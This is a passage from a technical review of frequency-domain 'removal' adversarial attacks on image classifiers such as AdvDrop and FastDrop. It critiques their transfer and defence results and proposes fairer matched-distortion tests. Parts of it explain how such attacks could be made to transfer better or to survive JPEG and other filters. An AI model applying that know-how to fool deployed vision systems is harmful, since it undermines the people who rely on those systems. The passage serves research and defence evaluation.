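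This does not necessarily make transformers less dependent on fine detail in photographs. The measurements concern the networks' internal activations, where a high frequency means a rapid change from one position to the next. A transformer turns the pixels of each patch into a list of numbers before self-attention begins. That list can record fine stripes within the patch, and smoothing across patches could leave the record intact. Zhang, Luo and colleagues included two types of transformer in their filtering tests, and accuracy rose as they restored finer detail.

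Researchers also disagree about what kind of detail convolutional networks use. *Informative Dropout for Robust Representation Learning* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) adopts the common account that these networks depend on texture more than shape. The best-known evidence is that they tend to label a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin as an elephant. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) objects to tests that force a choice between conflicting cues. It suppresses shape, texture and colour separately and finds that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape. Newer training methods and architectures, including transformers, considerably reduce that reliance. Small contours also contain high frequencies, so an attack that removes fine detail can damage local shape as well as texture. Its success therefore doesn't show which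 of the two the network was using.

### What AdvDrop's ablations removed

Duan and colleagues measured how a network copes when detail disappears without any attempt to mislead it. They deleted whole bands of DCT coefficients and, in a separate test, reduced the number of colour levels. All the photographs were ones that the network had labelled correctly:

| Change to the photographs | Accuracy |
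|---|---|
| Low frequencies deleted | 30.00 ± 1.02% |
| Middle frequencies deleted | 84.40 ± 8.11% |
| High frequencies deleted | 86.50 ± 0.76% |
| Colour depth of 6 bits | 99.90 ± 0.07% |
| Colour depth of 4 bits | 93.50 ± 0.05% |
| Colour depth of 2 bits | 11.10 ± 0.07% |

The researchers don't define the bands, and results for the middle band vary too much to rank it against the high band. Still, deleting all the high frequencies changed the label of only 13.5% of photographs. Zhang, Luo and colleagues found similarly that keeping only frequencies up to 65, which deletes almost three quarters of a 224 × 224 image's coefficients, lowered the ordinary network's accuracy only from 73.2% to 63.1%. AdvDrop, by contrast, changed nearly every label.

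The colour test shows the same gap in pixel values. A depth of 4 bits leaves 16 possible values per colour channel, spaced 17 brightness levels apart. Rounding to the nearest one moves a pixel value by up to 8 levels, and 93.5% of the labels stayed the same, whereas PGD changed every label with a limit of 4 levels.

Labels hardly changed until the colours became very coarse, which Duan and colleagues take as a reason to drop information in the frequency domain instead. But they compared a plain reduction in colour depth with an attack that uses gradients. A fairer comparison would also let the attacker use gradients to choose the colour levels.

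### Why chosen removal does more damage

A simplified classifier can account for the gap. Suppose it compares the right class with one wrong class by adding 10,000 contributions, one per frequency coefficient. For one photograph, 5,200 contributions each add 1 to the right class's lead and 4,800 each subtract 1, so the right class leads by 400. Deleting 1,000 coefficients at random lowers the lead to about 360, give or take 30. An attacker who knows which coefficients help the right class can delete 401 of them, about 4% of the total, and the classifier picks the wrong class.

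Random deletion does little harm because it takes away misleading contributions along with helpful ones. Deleting a whole band has the same drawback for an attacker. AdvDrop's gradients help it to remove mostly the helpful contributions, and many small losses then add up, much as many small additions do in Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation of FGSM. (Real networks aren't linear, and some coefficients matter far more than others, so the 4% is only illustrative.)

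FastDrop is closer to the average case, because its deletion order doesn't depend on the model, and this may partly explain its greater distortion.

### Where AdvDrop removes detail

Duan and colleagues also compared the regions where AdvDrop removes detail with the regions the network relies on. They estimated the latter using Grad-CAM, a gradient-based method for identifying which regions of an image supported a label. In a photograph of a cardoon, a thistle-like plant, the network relied mostly on the flower, and AdvDrop removed detail from both the flower and the calyx beneath it. In the penguin photograph, the network relied on the head, but AdvDrop mostly spared it. The researchers conclude that the two sets of regions overlap somewhat and that AdvDrop favours richly textured regions. They add that it tends to drop high frequencies more than low ones, but give no figures.

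Shi and colleagues' account of texture suggests why people might not notice these losses. They measure the information in a region by how surprising it is given its surroundings:

$$-\log P(\text{region}\mid\text{surrounding regions})$$

Texture scores low because it repeats, whereas edges and corners score high and tend to attract people's eyes. A patch of plumage can therefore have many large frequency coefficients for AdvDrop to coarsen and still be somewhere few people look closely.

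Two pictures show that AdvDrop can remove detail both inside and outside the region the network relies on, but not how often it does each. They also don't show that AdvDrop follows the network's attention, since ordinary JPEG compression would remove more detail from textured areas too. Comparing AdvDrop with ordinary compression on several hundred photographs would separate the attacker's choices from the effect of texture.

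Grad-CAM is also too coarse to pick out particular details. On a ResNet50 it typically produces a 7 × 7 grid, and each cell covers 16 of AdvDrop's blocks. A more direct test would be to restore the original detail one region at a time and check when the network predicts the correct label again.

### Deleted evidence or gained evidence

The results so far allow two readings of a successful removal attack. It may delete evidence for the right class, or the altered image may gain evidence for a wrong one. The network's probabilities can't tell these apart. A classifier computes a score $z_k$ for each class $k$ and converts the scores into probabilities:

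$$p_k=\frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Lowering the score for "goldfinch" by 5 gives the same probabilities as raising every other score by 5. AdvDrop's untargeted loss depends only on the probability of the correct label, so the attack can succeed by lowering that label's score or by raising the others.

Removing detail that the network uses to classify an image is enough to explain many successful untargeted attacks. In the spider photographs, the network gave one particular wrong label when the detail that distinguishes the species was missing, although nobody had added anything to suggest that label. Other attacks, especially FastDrop's, could succeed because filtered pictures differ from the images the network was trained on.

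In Chen and colleagues' ImageNet test, targeted AdvDrop attacks could make the network choose even the least likely label. Merely deleting what identifies a goldfinch would probably make the network choose another small bird, so the altered image must have gained evidence for the target label relative to the other classes.

That gain can come from evidence already in the picture. In the simplified classifier, an attacker who deletes only helpful coefficients leaves behind evidence for the wrong class. A goldfinch photograph contains thousands of faint patterns, and for almost any class, some of them may weakly favour it. If the attacker deletes whatever counts against the target, those patterns can then determine the label. On this view, the two readings describe the same process. But AdvDrop can also strengthen a coefficient, so its targeted success doesn't prove that deletion alone would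 be enough. A targeted attack that could only set coefficients to zero would test whether it is.

Ilyas and colleagues' training experiment could also be run on AdvDrop's targeted images, by labelling them with their target classes, training a new network on them and testing it on ordinary photographs. Accuracy well above guessing would mean that the coarsened images contain patterns typical of the target classes. Duan and colleagues didn't try this, and Ilyas and colleagues used only additive disturbances. Low accuracy would be harder to interpret, because Preetum Nakkiran, whose work Ilyas and colleagues cite, built adversarial examples that fool a network but can't teach a new one to classify ordinary images.

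## Tests of whether the examples fool other networks

If networks trained on similar photographs rely on the same fine detail, removing it to fool one network should often fool the others too. There are few published tests of this. Duan and colleagues made AdvDrop's images using one standard ResNet50 and tried them on one other network, and a later paper included AdvDrop in a broader comparison. FastDrop and AdvINN seem not to have been tested this way. Mou and colleagues ran FastDrop separately against each model, and Chen and colleagues retuned AdvINN for each classifier, so their success rates show only that the methods work on several networks.

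### AdvDrop on an adversarially trained ResNet50

The second network in Duan and colleagues' test was a ResNet50 that had learned from attacked images during training. They gave it images that seven attacks had made on the standard ResNet50:

| Attack | Success on the adversarially trained network |
|---|---|
| PGD, $\ell_\infty$ limit | 41.60% |
| FGSM | 42.60% |
| BIM, a repeated FGSM | 42.80% |
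| DeepFool | 42.95% |
| PGD, $\ell_2$ limit | 43.00% |
| C&W | 43.00% |
| AdvDrop | 44.50% |

AdvDrop scored highest, but by only 1.5 points. Seven quite different attacks scored within three points of one another, which suggests that most of each score has little to do with the attack. An adversarially trained network misclassifies more unaltered photographs than a standard one does, and the table seems to count those mistakes as successful attacks.

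DeepFool's score is the clearest sign of this, because DeepFool looks for the smallest change that fools the network it attacks. *Robustness (Python Library)* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), the source of the network, reports that a direct attack with an $\ell_2$ limit of 0.5 cuts a standard ResNet50's accuracy from 76.13% to 3.35%, so DeepFool should rarely need a larger change. The same attack lowers the accuracy of one of the library's adversarially trained networks only from 57.90% to 54.42%. Small changes made for a different network should have even less effect, so nearly all of DeepFool's 42.95% is probably ordinary error.

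The formula in Duan and colleagues' paper counts an image as a success if it changes the network's label. If they applied it to the labels the adversarially trained network gave the original images, its ordinary mistakes wouldn't count, and DeepFool would have had to change 43% of those labels. They more likely compared the network's answers with the correct labels, in which case the 43% includes ordinary mistakes.

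They don't say which of the library's three adversarially trained ImageNet networks they used. Their photographs were also easier than average, since the standard ResNet50 had labelled all of them correctly. The last column allows for this by assuming that the adversarially trained network is right only where the standard one is:

| Disturbances used in training | Error on all test photographs | Lowest possible error on the easier ones |
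|---|---|---|
| $\ell_2$ up to 3 | 42.10% | 23.9% |
| $\ell_\infty$ up to 4/255 | 37.58% | 18.0% |
| $\ell_\infty$ up to 8/255 | 52.09% | 37.1% |

The third network fits the attack results better than the first, because 42% lies well inside its range. The 42.10% in the first row appears to match the results exactly, but that network's error on the easier photographs should be lower. Duan and colleagues could have settled this by reporting the network's error on their 2,000 unaltered photographs.

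A rate near 43% on 2,000 images has a standard error of about 1.1 points, so a gap of 1.5 points could easily arise by chance between two separate samples. But the attacks presumably used the same photographs, which makes the comparison more sensitive. AdvDrop's lead over DeepFool is 31 images, which would be about three standard errors if the two attacks had different outcomes on only 100 photographs, but about one if they differed on 900. The paper doesn't report how many photographs had different outcomes.

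Even a real lead of 1.5 points would be weak evidence that examples made by removing information transfer better, because AdvDrop ran at its loosest limit while the $\ell_\infty$ attacks could change each pixel value by at most 4 levels. A general loss of image quality could account for 31 extra mistakes.

An adversarially trained target is also a poor test of transfer. In *RobustBlack*, Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) found that the success rate of LGV, a strong transfer attack, fell from 87.39% to 2.17% against a network with a 2020 defence of this kind. They counted only changes from the label that the network gave the unaltered image, so ordinary errors don't inflate their figures. An attack can therefore transfer well between standard networks but almost always fail in Duan and colleagues' test. Making the images on a robust network instead of a standard one raised success against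 robust targets by an average of 6.49 percentage points, so the choice of source network probably lowered the success rates of all seven attacks.

### AdvDrop between standard networks

Li, He and colleagues (2025), in *AdvAD*, provide a more useful comparison. AdvAD is an additive attack that builds up its disturbance over many small steps, and using fewer steps makes the disturbance stronger. The researchers ran it and several other untargeted attacks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, then tried the images on networks with standard training. Some of their results are:

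| Source | Attack | $\ell_2$ | ResNet-50 | MobileNet-V2 | Inception-V3 | VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | SSAH | 2.65 | source | 15.5% | 20.4% | 12.7% |
| ResNet-50 | AdvDrop | 3.17 | source | 17.3% | 23.1% | 15.8% |
| ResNet-50 | PerC-AL | 2.05 | source | 22.4% | 23.8% | 17.4% |
| ResNet-50 | AdvAD, 100 steps | 1.97 | source | 23.5% | 24.9% | 19.9% |
| ResNet-50 | PGD | 8.17 | source | 41.4% | 36.7% | 36.0% |
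| MobileNet-V2 | SSAH | 2.18 | 7.7% | source | 19.8% | 11.6% |
| MobileNet-V2 | AdvDrop | 3.16 | 9.7% | source | 22.7% | 15.0% |
| MobileNet-V2 | PerC-AL | 2.16 | 12.7% | source | 23.3% | 17.8% |
| MobileNet-V2 | AdvAD, 100 steps | 1.83 | 12.2% | source | 23.4% | 17.9% |
| MobileNet-V2 | PGD | 8.29 | 29.9% | source | 35.3% | 37.9% |

AdvDrop fooled its source network about 97% of the time, but the other networks at most 23.1%. PerC-AL and the 100-step version of AdvAD transferred better than AdvDrop on all six pairs of networks while changing the images less, whether measured by $\ell_2$ or LPIPS. With 1,000 steps, AdvAD transferred about as well as AdvDrop with a third of the $\ell_2$ distortion. Some of these gaps could be due to chance, since a rate of 17% on 1,000 images has a standard error of 1.2 points, but the results show no sign of an advantage for AdvDrop.

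PGD had a much higher success rate than AdvDrop, but it also changed the images about two and a half times as much, so the result doesn't show that PGD is better at equal distortion. Li and colleagues found a clear trade-off between how well an attack transfers and how hard it is to notice, and they consider attacks comparable only when their distortions are close.

Ordinary error probably inflates these figures too. Images from all the less visible attacks fooled Inception-V3 between 19.8% and 24.9% of the time, whichever network they came from. Attacks seldom correct a network's mistakes, so the lowest score in each column is a rough upper limit on that network's ordinary error. AdvDrop scores only 1.8 to 4.2 points above these minimums, whereas PGD scores more than 15 points above them.

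*Diffusion Models for Imperceptible and Transferable Adversarial Attack* (2023) supports this reading. In its tests, networks that PerC-AL hadn't attacked directly were almost as accurate on PerC-AL's images as on unaltered ones. AdvDrop scored lower than PerC-AL in Li and colleagues' table, so if PerC-AL hardly transfers, AdvDrop probably doesn't either, though the two papers may have used different settings.

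AdvDrop works on other architectures when the attacker tunes it to them. Li and colleagues used it to attack three networks directly: ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network; Swin, a transformer; and VisionMamba, which is neither. It succeeded at least 96.9% of the time on each, while PerC-AL succeeded only 10.3% of the time on ConvNeXt and 6.5% on VisionMamba. Each network evidently relies on detail that AdvDrop can coarsen without much visible damage, but the changes that mislead one network usually don't mislead another.

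### Motion blur

Guo, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Watch out! Motion is Blurring the Vision of Your Deep Neural Networks*, attack a classifier by making a photograph look as though something moved while the camera was taking it. Their starting point replaces each pixel $p$ with a weighted average of nearby pixels:

$$x'_p=\sum_{q\in N(p)} k_{pq}\,x_q,\qquad \sum_{q} k_{pq}=1$$

The attacker uses gradients to find weights $k_{pq}$ that mislead the classifier. When every pixel has its own weights, the attack succeeds often, but the result looks like added noise. Averaging can create new patterns because the attacker can blur one pixel and leave its neighbour sharp, but it can't change a perfectly flat area, where every average gives the same value.

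The full attack, called ABBA, restricts this freedom. A separate network first divides the photograph into a main object and a background. ABBA shifts each region in small steps, as if it were moving during the exposure, and averages the shifted copies. All the pixels in a region share the same weights, and the attack uses gradients to adjust these weights and the direction and length of the movement. This makes the attack closer to an ordinary blur, and so closer to removing information.

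Guo and colleagues claim that their motion-blur attack, ABBA, transfers to other networks better than additive attacks do. But ABBA limits how far regions move and how many copies it averages, while additive attacks limit changes to pixel values. A photograph can have natural-looking motion blur and still have lost far more detail than AdvDrop removes. Because the limits differ, the result doesn't show that removing information transfers better than adding noise for the same amount of damage.

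### Smooth disturbances and learned filters

*SmoothFool* (2019) is an additive attack that smooths the disturbance rather than the photograph, although Duan and colleagues list it among attacks that lose detail through smoothing. One experiment used VGG16 to create single patterns that each mislead the network on many photographs, then added them to images for four other networks. Smoother patterns transferred better up to a point, after which transfer to three of the networks declined. If networks share more of their sensitivity to coarse patterns than to fine ones, AdvDrop is at a disadvantage, since it mostly removes fine detail.

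Warnecke and Rieck (2026), in *Almost for Free*, found much stronger transfer by applying a tiny filter to every photograph. They compute $x'=x+x*k$, where $x*k$ replaces each pixel with a weighted sum of its 3×3 neighbourhood. The filter has nine weights per colour channel, 27 in all. They set these weights using gradients from one network on a few thousand training photographs, after which the attack needs no access to any network.

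The table gives each filter's success as a percentage of what the target network's own filter achieved. The researchers compared filters at two levels of peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), where 20 means a root-mean-square change of about 25 brightness levels and 30 means about 8:

| Filter tuned on | PSNR | VGG-13 | ResNet-50 | Inception-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-13 | 20 | 100% | 102% | 96% |
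| ResNet-50 | 20 | 93% | 100% | 82% |
| Inception-V3 | 20 | 86% | 69% | 100% |
| VGG-13 | 30 | 100% | 98% | 102% |
| ResNet-50 | 30 | 50% | 100% | 51% |
| Inception-V3 | 30 | 91% | 75% | 100% |

These percentages are relative to the success rate of each network's own filter. If that filter fools the network on 40% of photographs, a filter with a relative score of 75% fools it on 30%. The filters' changes are also much larger than the 2 levels typical of AdvDrop in Li and colleagues' test. Even so, most of the filters' effect carried over to other networks. Warnecke and Rieck suggest that filters with so few weights can hardly encode properties specific to one model.

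The filters only partly remove information. The researchers show one ResNet filter with its weights rescaled so that the largest has an absolute value of 1. If those weights were multiplied by 0.1, the filter would weaken a one-pixel checkerboard to 37% of its original strength but strengthen one-pixel vertical stripes by 11%. If they were multiplied by 0.2, it would reverse the checkerboard's light and dark squares and strengthen the stripes by 22%. The examples could fool other networks because of either the strengthened patterns or the weakened ones.

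Warnecke and Rieck also tried an edge detector that uses no information about the network, so any success it has applies to a model the attacker has never seen. Subtracting its output from the photograph worked slightly better than adding it. But its output is never negative, so subtraction darkens the pixels around edges without necessarily removing the edges. At the same PSNR, subtraction did worse than random noise on VGG, equally well on ResNet and slightly better on Inception.

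### Why removal might or might not transfer

If several networks learned to recognise a goldfinch partly from the same faint feather texture, removing that texture should make the bird harder for all of them to recognise. An attacker who adds noise has more freedom to create patterns that only one network responds to.

Kouni and colleagues found some support for the idea that networks share sensitivities to particular patterns. They designed an additive attack around Gabor patterns, which are waves confined to small regions of the image. Across pairs of standard ImageNet networks, images made to fool one network fooled the other 74.5% of the time on average, compared with 33.6% for AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks. The rate for a PGD attack based on Fourier frequencies was 32.8%, so working with frequencies isn't enough by itself to make the images fool other networks more often.

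They matched the attacks by giving each set of allowed disturbances the same volume. Equal volume doesn't guarantee equal distortion, since a long thin rectangle can have the same area as a square but reach much further from its centre. Some of their attack's advantage may therefore come from larger changes in certain directions.

Long, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Frequency Domain Model Augmentation for Adversarial Attack*, give a reason to expect poor transfer between networks. They computed how strongly each network's loss responds to each DCT coefficient and found that the resulting maps differed considerably. They argue that different networks may rely on different frequencies in the same image. A quantization table tuned to one network's gradients could therefore put most of its distortion into frequencies that another network hardly uses.

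In the simplified classifier from the previous section, an attacker overturned a lead of 400 by deleting 401 helpful coefficients. Suppose a second network has the same lead, but only three quarters of those coefficients help its right class, while the others count against it. Deleting them reduces its lead by only about 200, so it still gives the correct label. To fool both networks, the attacker would have to delete about 801 coefficients with this mix. An attack that stops soon after the first network fails will transfer poorly, even when the networks largely agree on which details matter. The same reasoning applies to additive attacks.

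Warnecke and Rieck's argument about small filters doesn't readily extend to AdvDrop, even though one quantization table has only 64 entries. Their filter has to work on thousands of photographs, while AdvDrop tunes its quantization steps to a single photograph and can exploit quirks in how one network processes it. Using a separate table for each block would give AdvDrop far more values to tune in this way. FastDrop's images might transfer better than AdvDrop's, because its deletion order isn't tuned to any network.

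AdvDrop's poor transfer may be partly fixable. Long and colleagues made additive attacks transfer better by repeatedly adding noise to the image, randomly strengthening or weakening its frequency coefficients, and averaging the gradients. This makes the attack less dependent on one network's sensitivities. An attacker could tune AdvDrop's table in the same way, or against several networks at once. Long and colleagues found that randomising frequencies block by block worked less well than randomising them across the whole image, but they didn't test whether block-by-block rounding has the same weakness.

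### A test at matched distortion

A fair test would use only photographs that every network labels correctly, so that ordinary mistakes aren't counted as successful attacks. Researchers would run AdvDrop and several additive attacks at a range of strengths on each source network, try the resulting images on all the others, and plot success against distortion. They would then compare attacks at the same LPIPS score, repeat the comparison at the same $\ell_2$ distance, and ask people whether the images looked equally damaged. These measures can rate lost detail differently, so an advantage under only one of them wouldn't be enough to show that an attack is better at fooling other networks.

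The attacks would also need the same chance to transfer. If PGD keeps raising the source network's loss after the predicted label changes, but AdvDrop stops at that point, the test partly measures when each attack stops. Every attack should therefore run until the source network is similarly confident in the wrong label, and any technique for improving transfer should be available to all of them.

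Ordinary JPEG compression at the same distortion would show how many errors come from lost quality alone. A second control would apply the quantization steps tuned for one photograph to a different one. If AdvDrop's images fooled other networks no more often than these controls, its gradient-based tuning would not have exploited anything the networks share. A version of AdvDrop that can only shrink coefficients would isolate the effect of removing information.

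A test that used separate photographs for each attack would need about 2,800 per attack to have an 80% chance of detecting a three-percentage-point difference between success rates near 20%. Using the same photographs for every attack would usually reduce that number.

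## Tests of defences that clean the input image

A defender who doesn't want to retrain a network can filter each image before the network classifies it. *Dithering Defense* (2026) describes the aim of this cleaning as destroying adversarial structure while preserving the picture's content. Duan and colleagues argue that AdvDrop resists such filters better than additive attacks do, because a filter that removes noise can't restore missing detail. AdvDrop had higher success rates in their tests, but they ran it at its loosest setting and didn't match its distortion to that of the other attacks.

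### How the filters work

*Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) explains that a median filter replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood. In a 3×3 window, one stray pixel of 140 among eight pixels of 100 becomes 100, while sharp edges mostly stay sharp. Dense noise is harder to remove. If an attack changes every pixel in a flat grey area from 100 to either 96 or 104, the filter can't recover the original value and returns whichever of the two is more common in the window. If the changes are independent, the direction of a pixel's own change affects its filtered value only when the other eight pixels split evenly, which happens in 27% of windows. Every pixel is still off by 4 after filtering, but the noise keeps only about 27% of its effect on a linear classifier.

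Bit-depth reduction rounds each colour value to one of a smaller set of values. Six bits leave 64 values, spaced about 4 brightness levels apart. If an attack changes every pixel by 1 level, about a quarter of the pixels cross a rounding boundary and move by 4 levels, so the average change is still 1 level. Rounding therefore preserves much of the disturbance's combined effect and mainly adds random error.

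Pixel deflection replaces randomly chosen pixels with nearby ones and then smooths the image. The randomness stops an attacker from predicting the exact result.

JPEG rounds an image's frequency coefficients, most of which are near zero in a photograph. At quality 30, most JPEG software rounds the brightness coefficients to multiples of step sizes that range from 17 to about 200. A disturbance that moves every pixel by 4 levels changes the coefficients by a root-mean-square of 4, so rounding erases most of the disturbance wherever the original coefficient was close to zero.

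The usual case for these filters assumes that the attack is surplus detail lying on top of an intact photograph. *Human Aligned Compression for Robust Models* (2025), for example, expects compression to eliminate some of the disturbance because compression discards detail. Writing $g$ for the filter and $f$ for the classifier, the defence is certain to work when

$$g(x')=g(x)\quad\text{and}\quad f(g(x))=y$$

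For the defence to work, the filter has to turn the attacked and original photographs into the same image, and the network has to recognise that image. A filter can work against a removal attack without restoring the missing detail, if it removes the same detail from the original.

### An added 3 and a lost 3

Suppose a coefficient in the photograph is 0 and an additive attack raises it to 3. JPEG with a step of 10 rounds it back to 0, which removes the disturbance. Now suppose AdvDrop has coarsened a coefficient of 23 to 20. JPEG with a step of 5 leaves it at 20, and the decoder cannot recover the 23. The same compression would have turned the original 23 into 25, so it widens the difference between the original and attacked coefficients from 3 to 5.

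Removal looks harder to undo in this comparison, but the two coefficients also differ in size. If both attacks act on the 23, the results are less one-sided:

| Filter's step | Original 23 | 20, after losing 3 | 26, after gaining 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 | 20 | 25 |
| 10 | 20 | 20 | 30 |
| 15 | 30 | 15 | 30 |
| 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The loss survives quantisation steps of 5 and 15, the gain survives a step of 10, and neither survives a step of 60. JPEG works well against additive noise mainly because much of the noise falls on coefficients near zero, and a removal attack can hardly change those coefficients.

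Heavy JPEG compression also cancels many removals, because it deletes any coefficient smaller than half the filter's step, whether or not an attacker already has. Strengthening a coefficient can have a more lasting effect. AdvDrop can turn a 23 into a 45 by using a step of 45. A filter with a step of 60 then rounds the 45 up to 60, although it would have rounded the original 23 down to 0. Some of AdvDrop's resistance to heavy compression may therefore come from detail that it strengthened.

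### AdvDrop's results on ImageNet

Duan and colleagues attacked an undefended ResNet50, then filtered the finished images and classified them again. The attacks took no account of the filters. Success rates were:

| Attack | No defence | 3×3 median | 6-bit colour | JPEG, quality 30 | Pixel deflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, $\ell_\infty$ | 100.00% | 90.65% | 70.50% | 62.50% | 85.10% |
| BIM | 100.00% | 90.25% | 69.20% | 33.80% | 81.50% |
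| FGSM | 91.90% | 91.80% | 66.05% | 49.60% | 81.40% |
| PGD, $\ell_2$ | 100.00% | 90.30% | 62.80% | 27.60% | 64.10% |
| DeepFool | 99.00% | 89.70% | 29.00% | 21.20% | 12.60% |
| C&W | 84.30% | 88.80% | 26.00% | 21.70% | 12.60% |
| AdvDrop | 100.00% | 95.35% | 82.60% | 80.00% | 95.65% |

AdvDrop has the highest success rate under every filter. In a separate test over a range of JPEG qualities, compression restored the correct label for fewer than 30% of AdvDrop's images even at the best quality, while most of PGD's images recovered at quality 30. The test probably used the weaker $\ell_2$ version of PGD, because the $\ell_\infty$ version still succeeded 62.50% of the time.

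Filters cause mistakes of their own, which inflate the attacks' success rates. At a JPEG quality of 10, the network's accuracy on unattacked photographs fell below 60%. DeepFool and C&W make small disturbances that filters remove easily, so their success rates, about 21% against JPEG at quality 30 and 13% against pixel deflection, give a rough upper limit on the mistakes caused by the filters themselves. AdvDrop's rates are far above both, so its images did withstand these two filters, at least at the setting used.

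The results for the median filter are much less informative. Every attack scored between 88.80% and 95.35%, and C&W did better with the filter than without it, so the filter must have caused some of the errors. DeepFool's 89.70% suggests that it caused most of them. A working 3×3 median filter shouldn't do that much damage. When Mou and colleagues put one in front of a ResNet50, the rate for BOA, the Bayesian attack, was 65.9%, almost the same as without a defence. If their filter had caused errors on nine photographs in ten, BOA's rate should have risen sharply. The filter in the AdvDrop test or its settings may have been wrong, and AdvDrop's lead of 3.55 points over FGSM in that column is weak evidence about the effect of removing information.

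### The shared 8×8 grid

AdvDrop may resist JPEG partly because both divide the photograph into 8×8 blocks. If AdvDrop rounds a frequency's coefficients to multiples of 20, JPEG with a step of 5, 10 or 20 on the same block grid does not change them. Coefficients altered by added noise are not generally multiples of the step, so JPEG can change them.

A defender could test this explanation by trimming three pixels from the top and left of each image before compressing it. Most JPEG blocks would then straddle four of AdvDrop's blocks, and the coefficients would no longer be multiples of AdvDrop's steps. If AdvDrop's success rate fell much further than it does with JPEG compression alone, the shared grid would be an important part of the explanation.

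JPEG's rounding probably doesn't match AdvDrop's exactly, because JPEG's steps at quality 30 seldom divide evenly into the steps AdvDrop uses, and JPEG normally converts the image to brightness and colour channels before rounding. The grid also can't explain AdvDrop's 82.60% with 6-bit colour or its 95.65% with pixel deflection, because neither filter uses JPEG's blocks.

### Unequal settings

For the defence tests, Duan and colleagues set AdvDrop's limit on quantization steps to 100, the loosest of the three they had tried, while the $\ell_\infty$ attacks could change each pixel value by at most 4 levels out of 255. They could also have tested AdvDrop at a limit of 20, where it alters images less and had already succeeded on 98.55% of undefended images. Whether AdvDrop's images at a limit of 100 are more distorted than PGD's depends on the measure. In Duan and colleagues' LPIPS comparison,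 AdvDrop's images at that limit were closer to the originals than PGD's. Chen and colleagues found a lower $\ell_2$ figure for AdvDrop than for PGD, but a larger maximum pixel change. Neither comparison covers all the attacks in the defence table at the settings used there.

The $\ell_2$ attacks had a limit of 0.06, but the paper doesn't state the scale. If 0.06 is a plain distance with pixel values from 0 to 1, spreading it over a whole image changes each value by about a twenty-fifth of one brightness level, which ordinary 8-bit rounding would largely erase. If it is a fraction of the photograph's own $\ell_2$ norm, the change could be around 8 levels. Without the scale, one can't tell whether AdvDrop's 80.00%, against 27.60% for $\ell_2$ PGD, reflects a better method or a much larger change to the image.

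Additive attacks can also differ widely from one another. Under JPEG, PGD had a success rate of 62.50% and BIM 33.80%, although both ran with the same limit and PGD differs mainly in starting from a random point. That gap of 28.70 points is wider than the 17.50 points between AdvDrop and PGD. The number or size of the steps may explain the gap between PGD and BIM.

PGD was far less successful in a newer test. *Keep It Real* (Räber, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) ran ten steps of PGD against a ResNet50 with the same limit of 4 levels, then passed the images through JPEG. Accuracy was 65.68%, compared with 70.30% on unattacked photographs that were also compressed, so PGD had lost nearly all its effect. The two tests used different settings for PGD and perhaps for JPEG, and the networks may have had different weights. A result for one configuration of PGD is evidently an unreliable standard for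 judging AdvDrop.

### How far past the boundary an attack goes

An attack is also more likely to survive a filter when the network favours the wrong label by a wide margin. In the simplified classifier described earlier, the right class starts 400 contributions ahead, and an attacker who deletes 401 helpful ones puts the wrong class ahead by 1. If a filter then erases a random half of the remaining contributions, the right class wins about half the time. If the attacker deletes 600 instead, the wrong class is ahead by 200. After the same filter, the wrong class still leads by about 100, give or take 50, and wins roughly 98% of the time. The filter would hardly ever change the label of the unattacked photograph.

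DeepFool and C&W are both designed to keep changes small, and they had the lowest success rates under every filter in the AdvDrop test. PGD can keep changing the image after the label has changed, and AdvDrop's loss also favours further changes. If AdvDrop used all its available updates, its images may have been well past the classifier's decision boundary. Part of its advantage could then come from the classifier's confidence in the wrong label, which an additive attack can also increase.

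AdvINN's results fit this explanation. Chen and colleagues raised the weight on misleading the classifier from 3 to as much as 400, which made the images more resistant to filters but the changes more visible. They found that images from PGD and StepLL, an additive attack that aims for the least likely class, withstood defences better but had much higher FID scores, and they considered these images too visibly altered to fool people.

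The AdvINN comparison plots success against FID, so it comes closer than the AdvDrop test to comparing attacks at equal distortion. For FID scores between 2 and 16, AdvINN beat every other attack under JPEG and most under bit-depth reduction. That range includes AdvDrop's ImageNet score of 9.7, so AdvINN, which both removes and adds information, resisted JPEG better than AdvDrop at a similar FID. However, the comparison used only the recommended settings for each rival attack, so it doesn't show how AdvDrop would perform at other settings.

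### An additive attack with less distortion

Li and colleagues compared AdvDrop with their additive attack AdvAD under JPEG and bit-depth reduction, using several strengths of each filter. They report that AdvAD did better at most strengths, although its perturbation on ResNet-50 was only a third as large as AdvDrop's in $\ell_2$ norm. They attribute this to AdvAD spreading its changes evenly over the image, whereas AdvDrop, PerC-AL and SSAH concentrate theirs in certain areas, where they may be easier to filter out.

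They also tested random smoothing, a defence that adds random noise to many copies of an image and takes the commonest label. The attackers worked only on the underlying network, and the defence then classified each finished image over 100 rounds. This test includes the error rate on unattacked photographs, which the AdvDrop table lacks:

| Noise level | Unattacked | SSAH | AdvDrop | AdvAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
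| 0.25 | 17.3% | 21.8% | 25.2% | 28.2% |
| 0.50 | 30.3% | 32.4% | 33.5% | 36.8% |
| 1.00 | 46.8% | 46.9% | 48.7% | 50.4% |

At the lowest noise level, AdvDrop raised the error rate by 7.9 percentage points and AdvAD by 10.9. AdvAD again distorted the images less, with an $\ell_2$ distance of 2.41 against AdvDrop's 5.97. At the highest noise level, AdvDrop raised the error rate by only 1.9 points. Adding noise doesn't restore the detail that AdvDrop removed, but it still defeated most of AdvDrop's images.

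### FastDrop under the same kinds of filter

If removal protected an attack from filters in general, FastDrop should show it too. Mou and colleagues tested it and several additive attacks on a ResNet50, again on ImageNet:

| Attack | No defence | 4-bit colour | 3×3 median | Pixel deflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HSJA | 100.0% | 99.7% | 98.5% | 15.2% |
| GeoDA-F | 100.0% | 100.0% | 98.3% | 18.7% |
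| GeoDA-S | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.5% | 47.4% |
| BOA | 67.4% | 64.1% | 65.9% | 67.7% |
| FastDrop | 100.0% | 99.5% | 90.1% | 44.8% |

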